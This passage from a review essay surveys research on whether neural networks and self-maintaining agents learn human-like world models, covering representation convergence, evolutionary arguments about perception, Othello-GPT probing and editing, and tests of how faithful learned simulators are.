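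Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the size of the networks distorts these scores. Two unrelated networks do not get a CKA score of zero. Their score grows with the ratio of the network's width $d$ to the number of items, and for pure random noise it works out at about $d/(n+d)$. The chance score for mutual neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on width. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, unrelated noise would score as follows:

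| Width of both networks | CKA | Mutual neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Depth also inflates scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. They repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find the score $\tau$ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

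$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for mutual neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore match vision models more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is compatible with the Platonic one, because two networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

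Even the local agreement is modest. Huh and colleagues' best score for mutual neighbours was about 0.16, which means the models shared about 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 out of ten by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to treating such convergence as evidence of a single underlying reality, since some of it may come from spurious correlations. Part of it can also be explained by the training data. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so both kinds of model, unlike a homeostatic agent, learned from things that people had found worth recording.

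Agreement between models does not show that their representations match human concepts either. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two independently trained models could converge on the same distinction even if humans have no concept for it. The distinction would then be a xeno-representation that both models share.

### Does fitness beat truth?

The main theoretical argument for divergence comes from research on evolution. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues argue that natural selection does not favour accurate perception. Donald Hoffman, a co-author, compares perception to a computer desktop, where the position of an icon is useful to the user but doesn't show where the file is on the disk.

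Suppose a resource ranges from 0 to 100, an organism does best at 50, and its senses have only four codes. It could divide the range into four equal bands (0–25, 25–50 and so on). Or it could assign codes by distance from 50, with one code each for distances of 0–12.5, 12.5–25, 25–37.5 and 37.5–50. The second scheme gives 20 and 80 the same code because both are 30 away from the ideal, even though 80 is four times as much as 20.

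A homeostatic agent's set value produces a peaked payoff. If the set value is 50, the agent's drive is 30 at both 20 and 80. Prakash and colleagues expect peaked payoffs to be common in nature because organisms need homeostasis.

The payoff scheme does better when the organism has to choose. With equal bands, the two middle codes are equally good on average, and so are the two outer ones, so four codes give only two grades of quality. But the comparison depends on where the bands lie. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* criticises an earlier simulation in which two of the "veridical" organism's bands met at the best quantity, so the organism could not tell good options from very good ones. It suggests moving the bands by half a width, which here would give bands of 0–37.5, 37.5–62.5, 62.5–87.5 and 87.5–100. The table shows how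 far from 50 an organism's chosen option is on average, if all quantities are equally common and the organism always chooses the best available code.

| Coding | Choice of two options | Choice of ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal bands of quantity | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Bands of quantity, moved half a width | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Bands of distance from 50 | 17.2 | 7.0 |

The organism using the payoff scheme still does better, but with ten options the organism that tracks quantity does almost as well once its bands are better placed.

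Prakash and colleagues' theorem is about something slightly different. It keeps the codes fixed and compares two rules for choosing between them. The "Truth" rule works out which state of the world most probably produced each code and picks the code whose most probable state has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" rule averages the payoff over all the states that could have produced the code. In their example, an organism chooses between two sensations, each of which could come from any of three foods:

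| | Food 1 (payoff 20) | Food 2 (payoff 4) | Food 3 (payoff 3) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given sensation A | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5.0 |
| Probability given sensation B | 3/15 | 3/15 | 9/15 | 6.6 |

The Truth rule identifies A as food 2 and B as food 3, so it picks A. The Fitness-only rule picks B because of the chance of getting food 1. An organism that considers only the most likely food for each option therefore gets less to eat.

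The theorem states that if payoffs and prior probabilities are random, Fitness-only will strictly dominate Truth with probability at least $(|X|-3)/(|X|-1)$, where $|X|$ is the number of codes. This is 1/3 for four codes and 0.98 for 101. The figure is doubtful because the proof calculates how often the two rules agree as if their choices were unrelated, which they aren't. For example, if every code corresponds to exactly one state of the world, the most probable state is the only possible one, so the two rules always agree, however many codes there are.

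Averaging over possibilities never does worse on average than assuming the most likely one is true. But the Fitness-only rule requires the probability of each state given the code, which is knowledge about the world. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) examines whether fitness in models like these requires truth or whether a shortcut would be enough. An organism could inherit the finished averages, 5.0 and 6.6, without knowing anything about foods, but it would have to learn or inherit new ones whenever the foods became more or less common.

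### Agents with changing needs

Representing a level only by its payoff has a serious drawback for an agent that regulates itself. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, recounts an earlier objection that such a code shows that a level is wrong but not whether it is too high or too low. An agent with a set value of 50 should eat at 20 and stop eating at 80, so it must represent the two levels differently even if their payoffs are equal. Self-maintenance therefore favours tracking the quantity itself, at least for the agent's own internal variables.

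The same applies to many things outside the agent, because its needs change. Suppose its set value for energy is 10 and its current energy is 6. A portion of 2 units takes it to 8 and a portion of 6 takes it to 12. Both leave a drive of 2, so the agent could use the same code for both portions. If its energy falls to 2, the portion of 2 leaves a drive of 6, while the portion of 6 still leaves a drive of 2. A single drive formula therefore acts like many different payoff functions.

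In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) used simulated evolution to test how perception evolves when payoffs vary. Their agents saw eleven quantities of a resource as only two colours, and chose between quantities according to the current payoff function. Each agent inherited a fixed assignment of colours to quantities, with occasional mutations, and agents with higher payoffs had more offspring. Berke and colleagues counted an assignment as veridical if one colour covered all the lower quantities and the other all the higher ones, which is true of only about 1% of the 2,048 possible assignments.

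With one payoff function, a veridical assignment became the most common in 8% of simulations. That share rose to 12% with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The winning assignments usually divided the quantities nearly evenly into low and high. This picture of the world is very coarse, but a person could easily understand it.

The result depends on the assignment staying the same when the goal changes. Berke and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that people's goals do not alter what they see, but artificial networks are not restricted in this way. A homeostatic agent usually receives its energy level and its view of the surroundings as inputs to the same network, so it could encode food one way when hungry and another way when full. An investigator who worked out the first code might then misread the second.

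Dalla Riva proves a more general version of the result for fixed codes. For two states of the world $w_1$ and $w_2$, let

$$\sigma^2(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1) - f(w_2))^2\big]$$

be the average squared difference between their payoffs over all the tasks $f$ that the agent faces. If this is above zero and the agent has enough codes, the best code keeps the two states apart. In the energy example, let payoff be the negative of the drive that remains after a meal. If the agent is at 6 on 90% of occasions and at 2 on the other 10%, the value for the two portions is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 4^2 = 1.6$, so it should distinguish them. If the value is zero, the agent can merge the states at no cost. Dalla Riva calls this *ecological veridicality*, since an agent with many tasks tracks only the distinctions that those tasks require.

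Those distinctions may not be the ones people would name. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, worked through every way of grouping four equally likely states. The four states could be two lights that are each on or off, with food available when exactly one of them is on:

| What the agent distinguishes | Information kept | Left light readable | Right light readable | Food predicted |
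|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one light on, or not | 1 bit | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Left off; left only; both on | 1.5 bits | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| All four states | 2 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent in the first row predicts food perfectly, but a probe for either light would do no better than guessing. The agent in the second row has more information, and a probe can read one familiar concept from it perfectly, but it predicts food less well. This small model has not been peer reviewed, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The first agent's concept, "exactly one light on", is easy to understand, so a failed search for expected concepts does not mean that an agent's concept is strange.

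### Models that predict only what matters

Machine learning can also produce a model that leaves out whatever doesn't affect payoff. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues' *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020) describes MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plans with a model it has learned. Training requires the model to predict the reward, the value of the resulting position and the move that the search will favour, but doesn't require its internal states to resemble the board or the screen.

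Grimm, Barreto and colleagues gave this idea a formal basis in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same result whenever the agent uses them to update its estimates of value. When the rewards match, this means that for each of the value functions $v$, the models agree on

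$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

the average value of the next state, for the actions that the policies take.

Suppose a robot drives onto a rough path. It may cross cleanly, cross slowly, or jam a wheel, and it assigns these outcomes values of 10, 6 and 2.

| | Clean (value 10) | Slow (value 6) | Jam (value 2) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7.6 |
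| Robot's model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.6 |

The robot's model puts the risk of a jam at twice its true value, but this doesn't change the robot's choices. An operator who read the model as a forecast would expect twice as many jams as occur. If the robot also had a goal that depended only on avoiding jams, its chance of success would be 0.9 under the true probabilities and 0.8 under the robot's model. Only the true probabilities fit both goals.

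Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as policies and value functions are added, until only the true model is left. This agrees with the results on fixed codes and with the method for extracting a world model from an agent that can pursue many goals. A self-maintaining agent with a few stable needs has more freedom than such an agent to leave things out of its model or distort them. MuZero has only one goal per game, winning or scoring, so its model is not guaranteed to be accurate beyond what that goal requires. It may still learn more, because value equivalence describes only the minimum that training requires.

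### Orbits without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *inductive bias probe*, a test for networks that predict well without having learned the concepts people would use. The researchers give a trained network a small amount of data on a new task that would be simple for anyone with the relevant concept, and then examine how the network generalises. They do not try to read the concept from its internal states.

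Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It predicted positions on new orbits almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, so it falls to a quarter when the distance $r$ doubles. The network's predicted forces did not follow this rule. An automated search for the formula that best fit them returned nonsensical expressions, including one with a sine inside another sine, and the formula changed with the sample of solar systems.

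So the network had learned to continue orbits without learning a general law of force. Its representations may still have been familiar to people, because it might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses. Kepler described planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them, and could predict positions without a law of gravitation. An inductive bias probe tests for one proposed concept at a time, so a negative result doesn't show what the network learned instead.

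Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The networks tended to treat two different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, because legal moves were what they were trained to predict. A homeostatic agent might similarly group places by what it can do there to recover energy, although nobody has run this test on one.

### Chess concepts, old and new

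AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, gives some evidence that machines can arrive at human concepts without human data. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed its network at many layers and stages of training for concepts that human players use, such as material, mobility and king safety. They could read many of these concepts much more accurately after training than before. When they used human concepts to approximate the network's evaluation of positions, material mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later.

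The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, also compared versions of AlphaZero by studying their games, and he saw improvements that a human coach would recognise. Between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, AlphaZero mainly came to understand the value of material better. By 64,000 steps it was handling king safety better in unbalanced positions, and by 128,000 it could better judge which attacks would succeed.

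These results are strong evidence of agreement, but chess is a favourable case. AlphaZero has the same board, rules and goal as human players, and a concept such as king safety is useful to any player trying to avoid checkmate. A self-maintaining machine may share people's surroundings but not their bodies. The probes also show only that the network contains information about these concepts, not how it uses that information.

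In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected, and searched for directions in its internal activity that separated the two. They kept only directions that were teachable and novel. A direction was teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and improve on new ones. It was novel if activity from AlphaZero's games could account for it better than activity from human games.

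Four leading grandmasters each solved 12 or 16 puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to further puzzles, and then tried 12 or 16 new ones. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. The results are only suggestive, because the smallest gain was one extra puzzle and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Even so, they are the best available evidence that people can use examples to learn something from a machine's internal states that nobody had put into words.

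This result is limited as evidence about alien concepts because Schut and colleagues discarded any direction that a weaker network could not learn. The discarded directions might well have included a concept that no human could learn.

### Finding a missing concept

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect that people's concepts are incomplete before anyone knows what is missing. It gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but descending below the surface of the round Earth shortens both. Without the concept of depth, the traveller can't make sense of this.

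Parisini and colleagues look for such contradictions in a network by comparing the directions that represent known concepts with directions that another algorithm finds in the network's activity without labels. They measure similarity on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, and give more weight to directions that affect the network's answer. Let $Z$ be the similarity between two known concepts, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be their similarities to an unlabelled direction. The three directions are *frustrated* if $Z$ and the product $S_1 S_2$ have opposite signs.

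For the traveller, $Z$ might be $-0.6$, because the two distances are negatively related. Depth shortens both, so its similarities to them might be $-0.5$ and $-0.7$, with a product of $+0.35$. That positive product suggests that the distances should be positively related, which conflicts with the negative $Z$. The strength of this frustration is 0.35. Parisini and colleagues average the strongest case for each pair of known concepts to get a score for the whole network.

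In 50 simulations, a network had to judge whether a treasure was within a certain distance, on both a round and a flat Earth. The frustration score was significantly higher for the round Earth ($p = 0.005$). An ordinary similarity measure, which was not weighted for the network's answer, showed no significant difference between the two ($p = 0.12$). The paper reports that frustration is also detectable in models trained on real language and images, and that adding the missing concept to an interpretable model changes how it relates the concepts it already has.

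This test could draw attention to a gap that a probe for known concepts would miss, but it detects only gaps that create a contradiction. In the flat-Earth simulations, depth still affected the distance to the treasure, but it had no connection with the two known distances and so should have caused no frustration. Similarly, if each of the two lights is equally likely to be on or off, "exactly one on" has no correlation with either light, so the test would not warn someone who knew only the individual lights. Even when the test does give a warning, a person still has to work out what the unlabelled direction represents, such as depth.

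### Concepts people lack and concepts they could not learn

People can learn most of the unfamiliar concepts in these studies, so those would not count as xeno-representations. Pierucci and colleagues note that lacking a word is different from lacking a concept. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can still see the difference.

Some concepts may be easy to explain but hard to use. Suppose a robot responds to whether an odd number of thirty sensors are active. Anyone can understand the rule and check it by counting, but nobody could recognise the pattern at a glance while the robot is moving. This would be a practical problem for oversight rather than a limit on human understanding, and an operator could write a program to do the counting.

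Showing that people could not learn a concept is much harder, because they might succeed with better examples or more time. Schut and colleagues' method suggests a partial test. Investigators could show people many situations in which an internal state of an agent is active and many in which it is not, then ask them to predict whether it is active in new situations. They could give the same examples to a second network. If the network learned to predict the state and people did not, even after long practice, the state would be a reasonable candidate for a concept people cannot learn. If people succeeded, they could use what they had learned to predict the agent, whether or not they could explain it.

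Researchers studying a self-maintaining machine would also have to give people the right instruments. For example, people watching video of the delivery robot would probably need to see its motor temperature alongside the video to understand how it groups surfaces.

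## Can researchers find and verify a learned world model?

To predict what a network will do, researchers need to know which concepts it has learned, find where it represents the current situation, and check that its behaviour follows from that representation. They have made the most progress with networks that play small board games, and have recently moved on to agents that learn a simulator of their surroundings and use it to plan. None of these networks maintains itself, although one of the tests uses a survival game.

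### A board inside a network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or H6, and learned to predict the next square. Its training data contained no description of the board, colours or rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

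Memorisation could not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without the games that began with one specific move out of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a small hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because those layers also use unedited activity from earlier moves and can undo the change,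 as the very next layer did in one example.

If the network uses the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the edited board. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The original predictions averaged 2.68 such errors when scored against the edited board, and the predictions after the edit averaged 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 2.59 before the edit and 0.06 after. This is strong evidence that the board affects the network's next prediction, even in positions unlike any it encountered in training.

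### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the researchers had used the wrong labels, which made the representation look complicated. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for each. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the network therefore needs to track only which discs belong to the player about to move. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probe accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

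A disc's colour depends on who owns it and whose turn it is:

| Disc | Player to move | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | Black |
| Yours | White | Black |
| Mine | White | White |
| Yours | Black | White |

A linear probe gives each fact a weight and adds the weights up. The two rows for black discs contain "mine", "yours", "black to move" and "white to move" once each, and so do the two rows for white discs. The black rows therefore have the same total score as the white rows whatever the weights, so a linear probe cannot put both black rows above a threshold and both white rows below it. A nonlinear probe can combine the two facts, so it can report colours even if the network stores only ownership.

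The original linear probes had probably learned which squares were empty but little about colour. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that identified these perfectly and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. Identifying empty squares is also fairly easy, because a square is occupied once its name appears in the list of moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed a definition under which occupancy would not count as learned but ownership would, since ownership depends on every capture so far.

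The right labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the network's activity to switch a disc between the opponent's and the player's, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A different vector erased a disc from the network's representation of the board and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Researchers could easily make the same mistake with a self-maintaining robot. Suppose the robot stores whether its charger is ahead or behind, and researchers probe for whether the charger is north or south. The charger is north if it is ahead of a robot facing north or behind one facing south, so the robot's table has the same form as Othello's. A linear probe for "north" would fail, and the researchers might conclude that the robot had no simple representation of where its charger is. In Othello, the right labels were easy to understand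 once someone thought of them.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board's layout and that their learned features were very similar.

### A board built from shortcuts

Finding the board in the network does not explain how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, presents evidence that the network relies on many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule fires even when B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers have to correct the error. Other units respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corner squares are rarely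 legal early in a game.

To predict legal moves, the network uses units that respond to particular arrangements of discs. The report found units in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly recognised 75.2% of the 1,036 arrangements that can make a move legal. The report suggests the network probably has no single compact algorithm for Othello, but doesn't rule one out.

Readers who commented on the report questioned how much this shows. A program that checks every square for legal moves would also look like many separate local checks if it ran them all at once. Updating the board after each move, the obvious way to track it, can take up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers, so local rules may be a sensible way for this architecture to compute the board. The network can have a real internal representation of the board and still make mistakes that a simple program would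 not.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. They trained a small decision tree to predict each unit's activity from the board, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced units like these with the corresponding trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the units instead.

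They also tested whether the rules were specific to particular arrangements of discs. For each square, they chose two arrangements that made a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and switched off the units whose rules matched the first. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions with the first arrangement and in 7.9% of those with the second. So the rules identified units with the expected effect, but in most positions the network could still predict the move without those units.

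Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. When few squares are left, the empty squares and their surroundings may provide enough information to find the legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. A successful edit therefore shows that the network uses this representation, but does not rule out that it also uses other information.

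### Plans in Sokoban

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves without trying to win. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent with a goal, solving Sokoban puzzles. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers did not give it a separate world model to plan with. They still found plans in its internal activity, and altering those plans changed its behaviour.

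An agent's internal plan is more useful for predicting its behavior than its internal representation of the board, because the plan covers several future moves. Many of the homeostatic agents described earlier also learn without a separate world model, and they too can make mistakes that they cannot reverse. Researchers could look for plans in these agents in the same way, for example by reading an agent's planned route to food and then redirecting it.

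### Learned simulators

Some agents have a separate world model, which developers train to predict what happens after each action. The agent can use this model to test actions before taking them, or to learn from simulated experience. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes a *trajectory*, a sequence of events in the real environment, from a *rollout*, a sequence the model generates.

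DreamerV3, one of the agents that Heins and colleagues compared with AXIOM, is a typical example. It has a recurrent state that carries memory from step to step, and a second state that it samples at random to represent the current moment. Each new camera image helps determine the second state during a trajectory, but a rollout has no new images. The model then has to predict that state from memory, and any error affects the next prediction.

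Since designers put the simulator there on purpose, researchers know where to look. The harder problem is to find out whether its predictions are right. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what a correct model would do. Let $s$ be the real situation, $a$ an action and $f$ the real change that follows. Let $r(s)$ be the internal state that the model forms in that situation, and $\hat f$ the change it imagines. The model is *faithful* if

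$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))$$

In a faithful world model, simulating an action must lead to the same internal state as taking the action and observing the result. The model must also have different internal states for different situations. Otherwise, a useless model with the same state for every situation would meet the first requirement.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. They ran the same actions in the real environment and in the learned model, then measured how well the model's predicted internal states matched the ones it formed from real observations. A perfect match scores 100%. The table gives results for a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Some versions received the true positions and velocities as input, while others received a camera image and the true velocities.

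| System and input | Match after 10 steps | Match after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, one image plus velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

For both TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, task performance was a misleading guide to the accuracy of the world model. TD-MPC2 did almost as well with the image as with the true state, although after 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time, its predictions were almost unrelated to what actually happened. LeWorldModel's predictions were accurate for 30 steps, but its reward was low. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider explain that swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over that period was not enough to plan the whole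 movement.

Camera images made prediction harder partly because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. When TD-MPC2 had to estimate velocities from three images, its match after 10 steps was only 29.6%. The form of the input also mattered, even when no information was missing. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the true state with a reversible formula, which kept all the information. LeWorldModel still solved the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two. Its difficulty with its input was similar to the difficulty people had reading Othello-GPT's board when they described it in the wrong terms.

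Even if a probe can read the current state perfectly from an agent, the agent may not be able to predict what its actions will do. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the true simulator and added noise to the simulator's predictions. The planner's reward fell, but probes still read the current state perfectly because the noise affected only the predictions of what would come next.

According to the paper's abstract, none of the systems solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully. This describes the camera-based versions better than the others, since LeWorldModel matched the real future almost perfectly and earned a high reward when it received the true state. The test data also came from random actions, whereas TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learn largely from their own behaviour, so some of the mismatch may come from unfamiliar situations. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the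 results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, not as a rule about all such systems.

### Real and imagined effects

An agent that chooses between actions may not need to predict everything correctly, because the difference each action makes matters most. A robot whose simulator always predicts too much heat can still choose the cooler of two routes if it predicts the difference between them correctly. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether actions have the same effects in a model's predictions as in reality. The interventions are changes to the agent's actions, not edits to its internal activity.

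The main experiment used a simulated running animal called Cheetah. Starting from the same real situation, Vakalis ran matched sequences of actions for five steps in the environment and in the model's imagination, then compared their effects on the animal's speed. Before interpreting the comparison, Vakalis checked whether a linear probe could read the current speed from the model's internal state, and whether it could detect the actions' real effects when the model observed what happened. Without these checks, a poor result might come from the probe instead of the model's imagination.

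The table reports $R^2$ scores, where 1 is a perfect prediction of the effects and a score below 0 is worse than predicting no effect. The second model, PreJEPA, predicts changes in the output of an image network that others had trained. In the second task, a simulated finger spins a hinged object.

| Task and model | Real effects, read by the probe | Imagined effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
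| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | about 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

All three versions of LeWorldModel on Cheetah passed both checks, but their predictions of what actions would do were much worse than no prediction. The models responded to the actions, and their imagined internal states changed in roughly the right direction overall. However, the speed component of that change was about twice as large as it should have been and almost unrelated to the real effect. A general measure of similarity between real and imagined states would not have revealed this error.

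For LeWorldModel on Cheetah, the probe captured less than a fifth of the variation in the real effects. The probe did much better on Finger, where two of the three versions predicted the effects partly right and one got them badly wrong. These versions differed only in their random training seed, so researchers cannot check one and assume that the others are equally sound. PreJEPA predicted hardly any effect. All eleven models did worse than the same probe did when it was given the real outcome.

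Accuracy at predicting reward was a poor guide here too. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah. The largest was among the best at predicting reward, but it made the worst predictions about speed and similar quantities, and its performance collapsed when it planned. Similarly, a designer who monitored only how well a homeostatic agent predicted its drive could misjudge the agent's predictions about its surroundings.

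### How long an edit lasts

An edit to Othello-GPT only has to change the next prediction. In a rollout, each prediction feeds into the next, so the edit's effect could fade, grow or change. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how long the effect of a single edit lasts in three simulators. DreamerV3 relies on its recurrent state, DIAMOND generates each new image from the last four, and STORM uses a transformer that looks back over earlier states. The tasks were the cart and pole, the platform game CoinRun, and Crafter, a survival game whose player has to eat, drink and sleep. Crafter comes closest to self-maintenance, but the experiment scored the map, not the player's needs.

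Each model made four predictions without any edit. Yao and colleagues then edited its activity once and let it make eight more predictions by itself. They compared these with the predictions of an unedited copy that received the same actions and random numbers.

The most powerful edit, called a *reference patch*, replaced part of the model's activity with the activity it would have had if it had observed the real outcome. This is not a practical tool because it requires knowing the outcome, but it measures how much a correction at that point could achieve. The ten practical methods had to learn from earlier examples which correction to make. Two of them used probes directly, pushing the activity in the direction a probe associated with the right answer. The table gives the improvement over the unedited copy in percentage points. Each task has its own measure of accuracy, so only results for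 the same task are comparable.

| Model and task | Reference patch, at once | Reference patch, average of next 8 steps | Best practical method, average of next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, cart and pole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, cart and pole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
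| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, cart and pole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference patch improved later predictions in all nine cases, so a single edit can have a lasting benefit. In five cases, the benefit shrank as the rollout continued. In Yao and colleagues' test of STORM on CoinRun, for example, the patch raised accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the patch, so the advantage had fallen from 24.2 points to 8.7.

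The practical methods achieved much less, and many of their gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Some corrections were too weak, and others pointed in the wrong direction. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, adding a vector taken from a probe removed nearly all the errors. But Othello has exact labels for every square, and Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games available for training their probes, while the practical methods in Crafter learned from only 15 edits in 15 episodes. More data might close some of the gap.

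Training an edit for its later effects sometimes helped. Yao and colleagues adapted one method to minimise errors over the four steps after the edit instead of at the moment of the edit. For DIAMOND on the cart and pole, this raised the method's average gain over eight steps from 0.32 to 3.24 points. On CoinRun, the same change turned a gain of 0.39 into a loss of 1.17.

Yao and colleagues tested how an edit's effect persists by restoring one part of the model at a time to its unedited value one step after the edit. In DIAMOND, most of the later effect disappeared when they restored the newest image. In DreamerV3, it disappeared when they restored the recurrent state but mostly persisted when they restored the sampled state. In STORM, both the current state and the record of earlier states carried part of the effect. An engineer who wants to change DreamerV3's predictions for more than a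 moment therefore needs an edit that affects its recurrent state.

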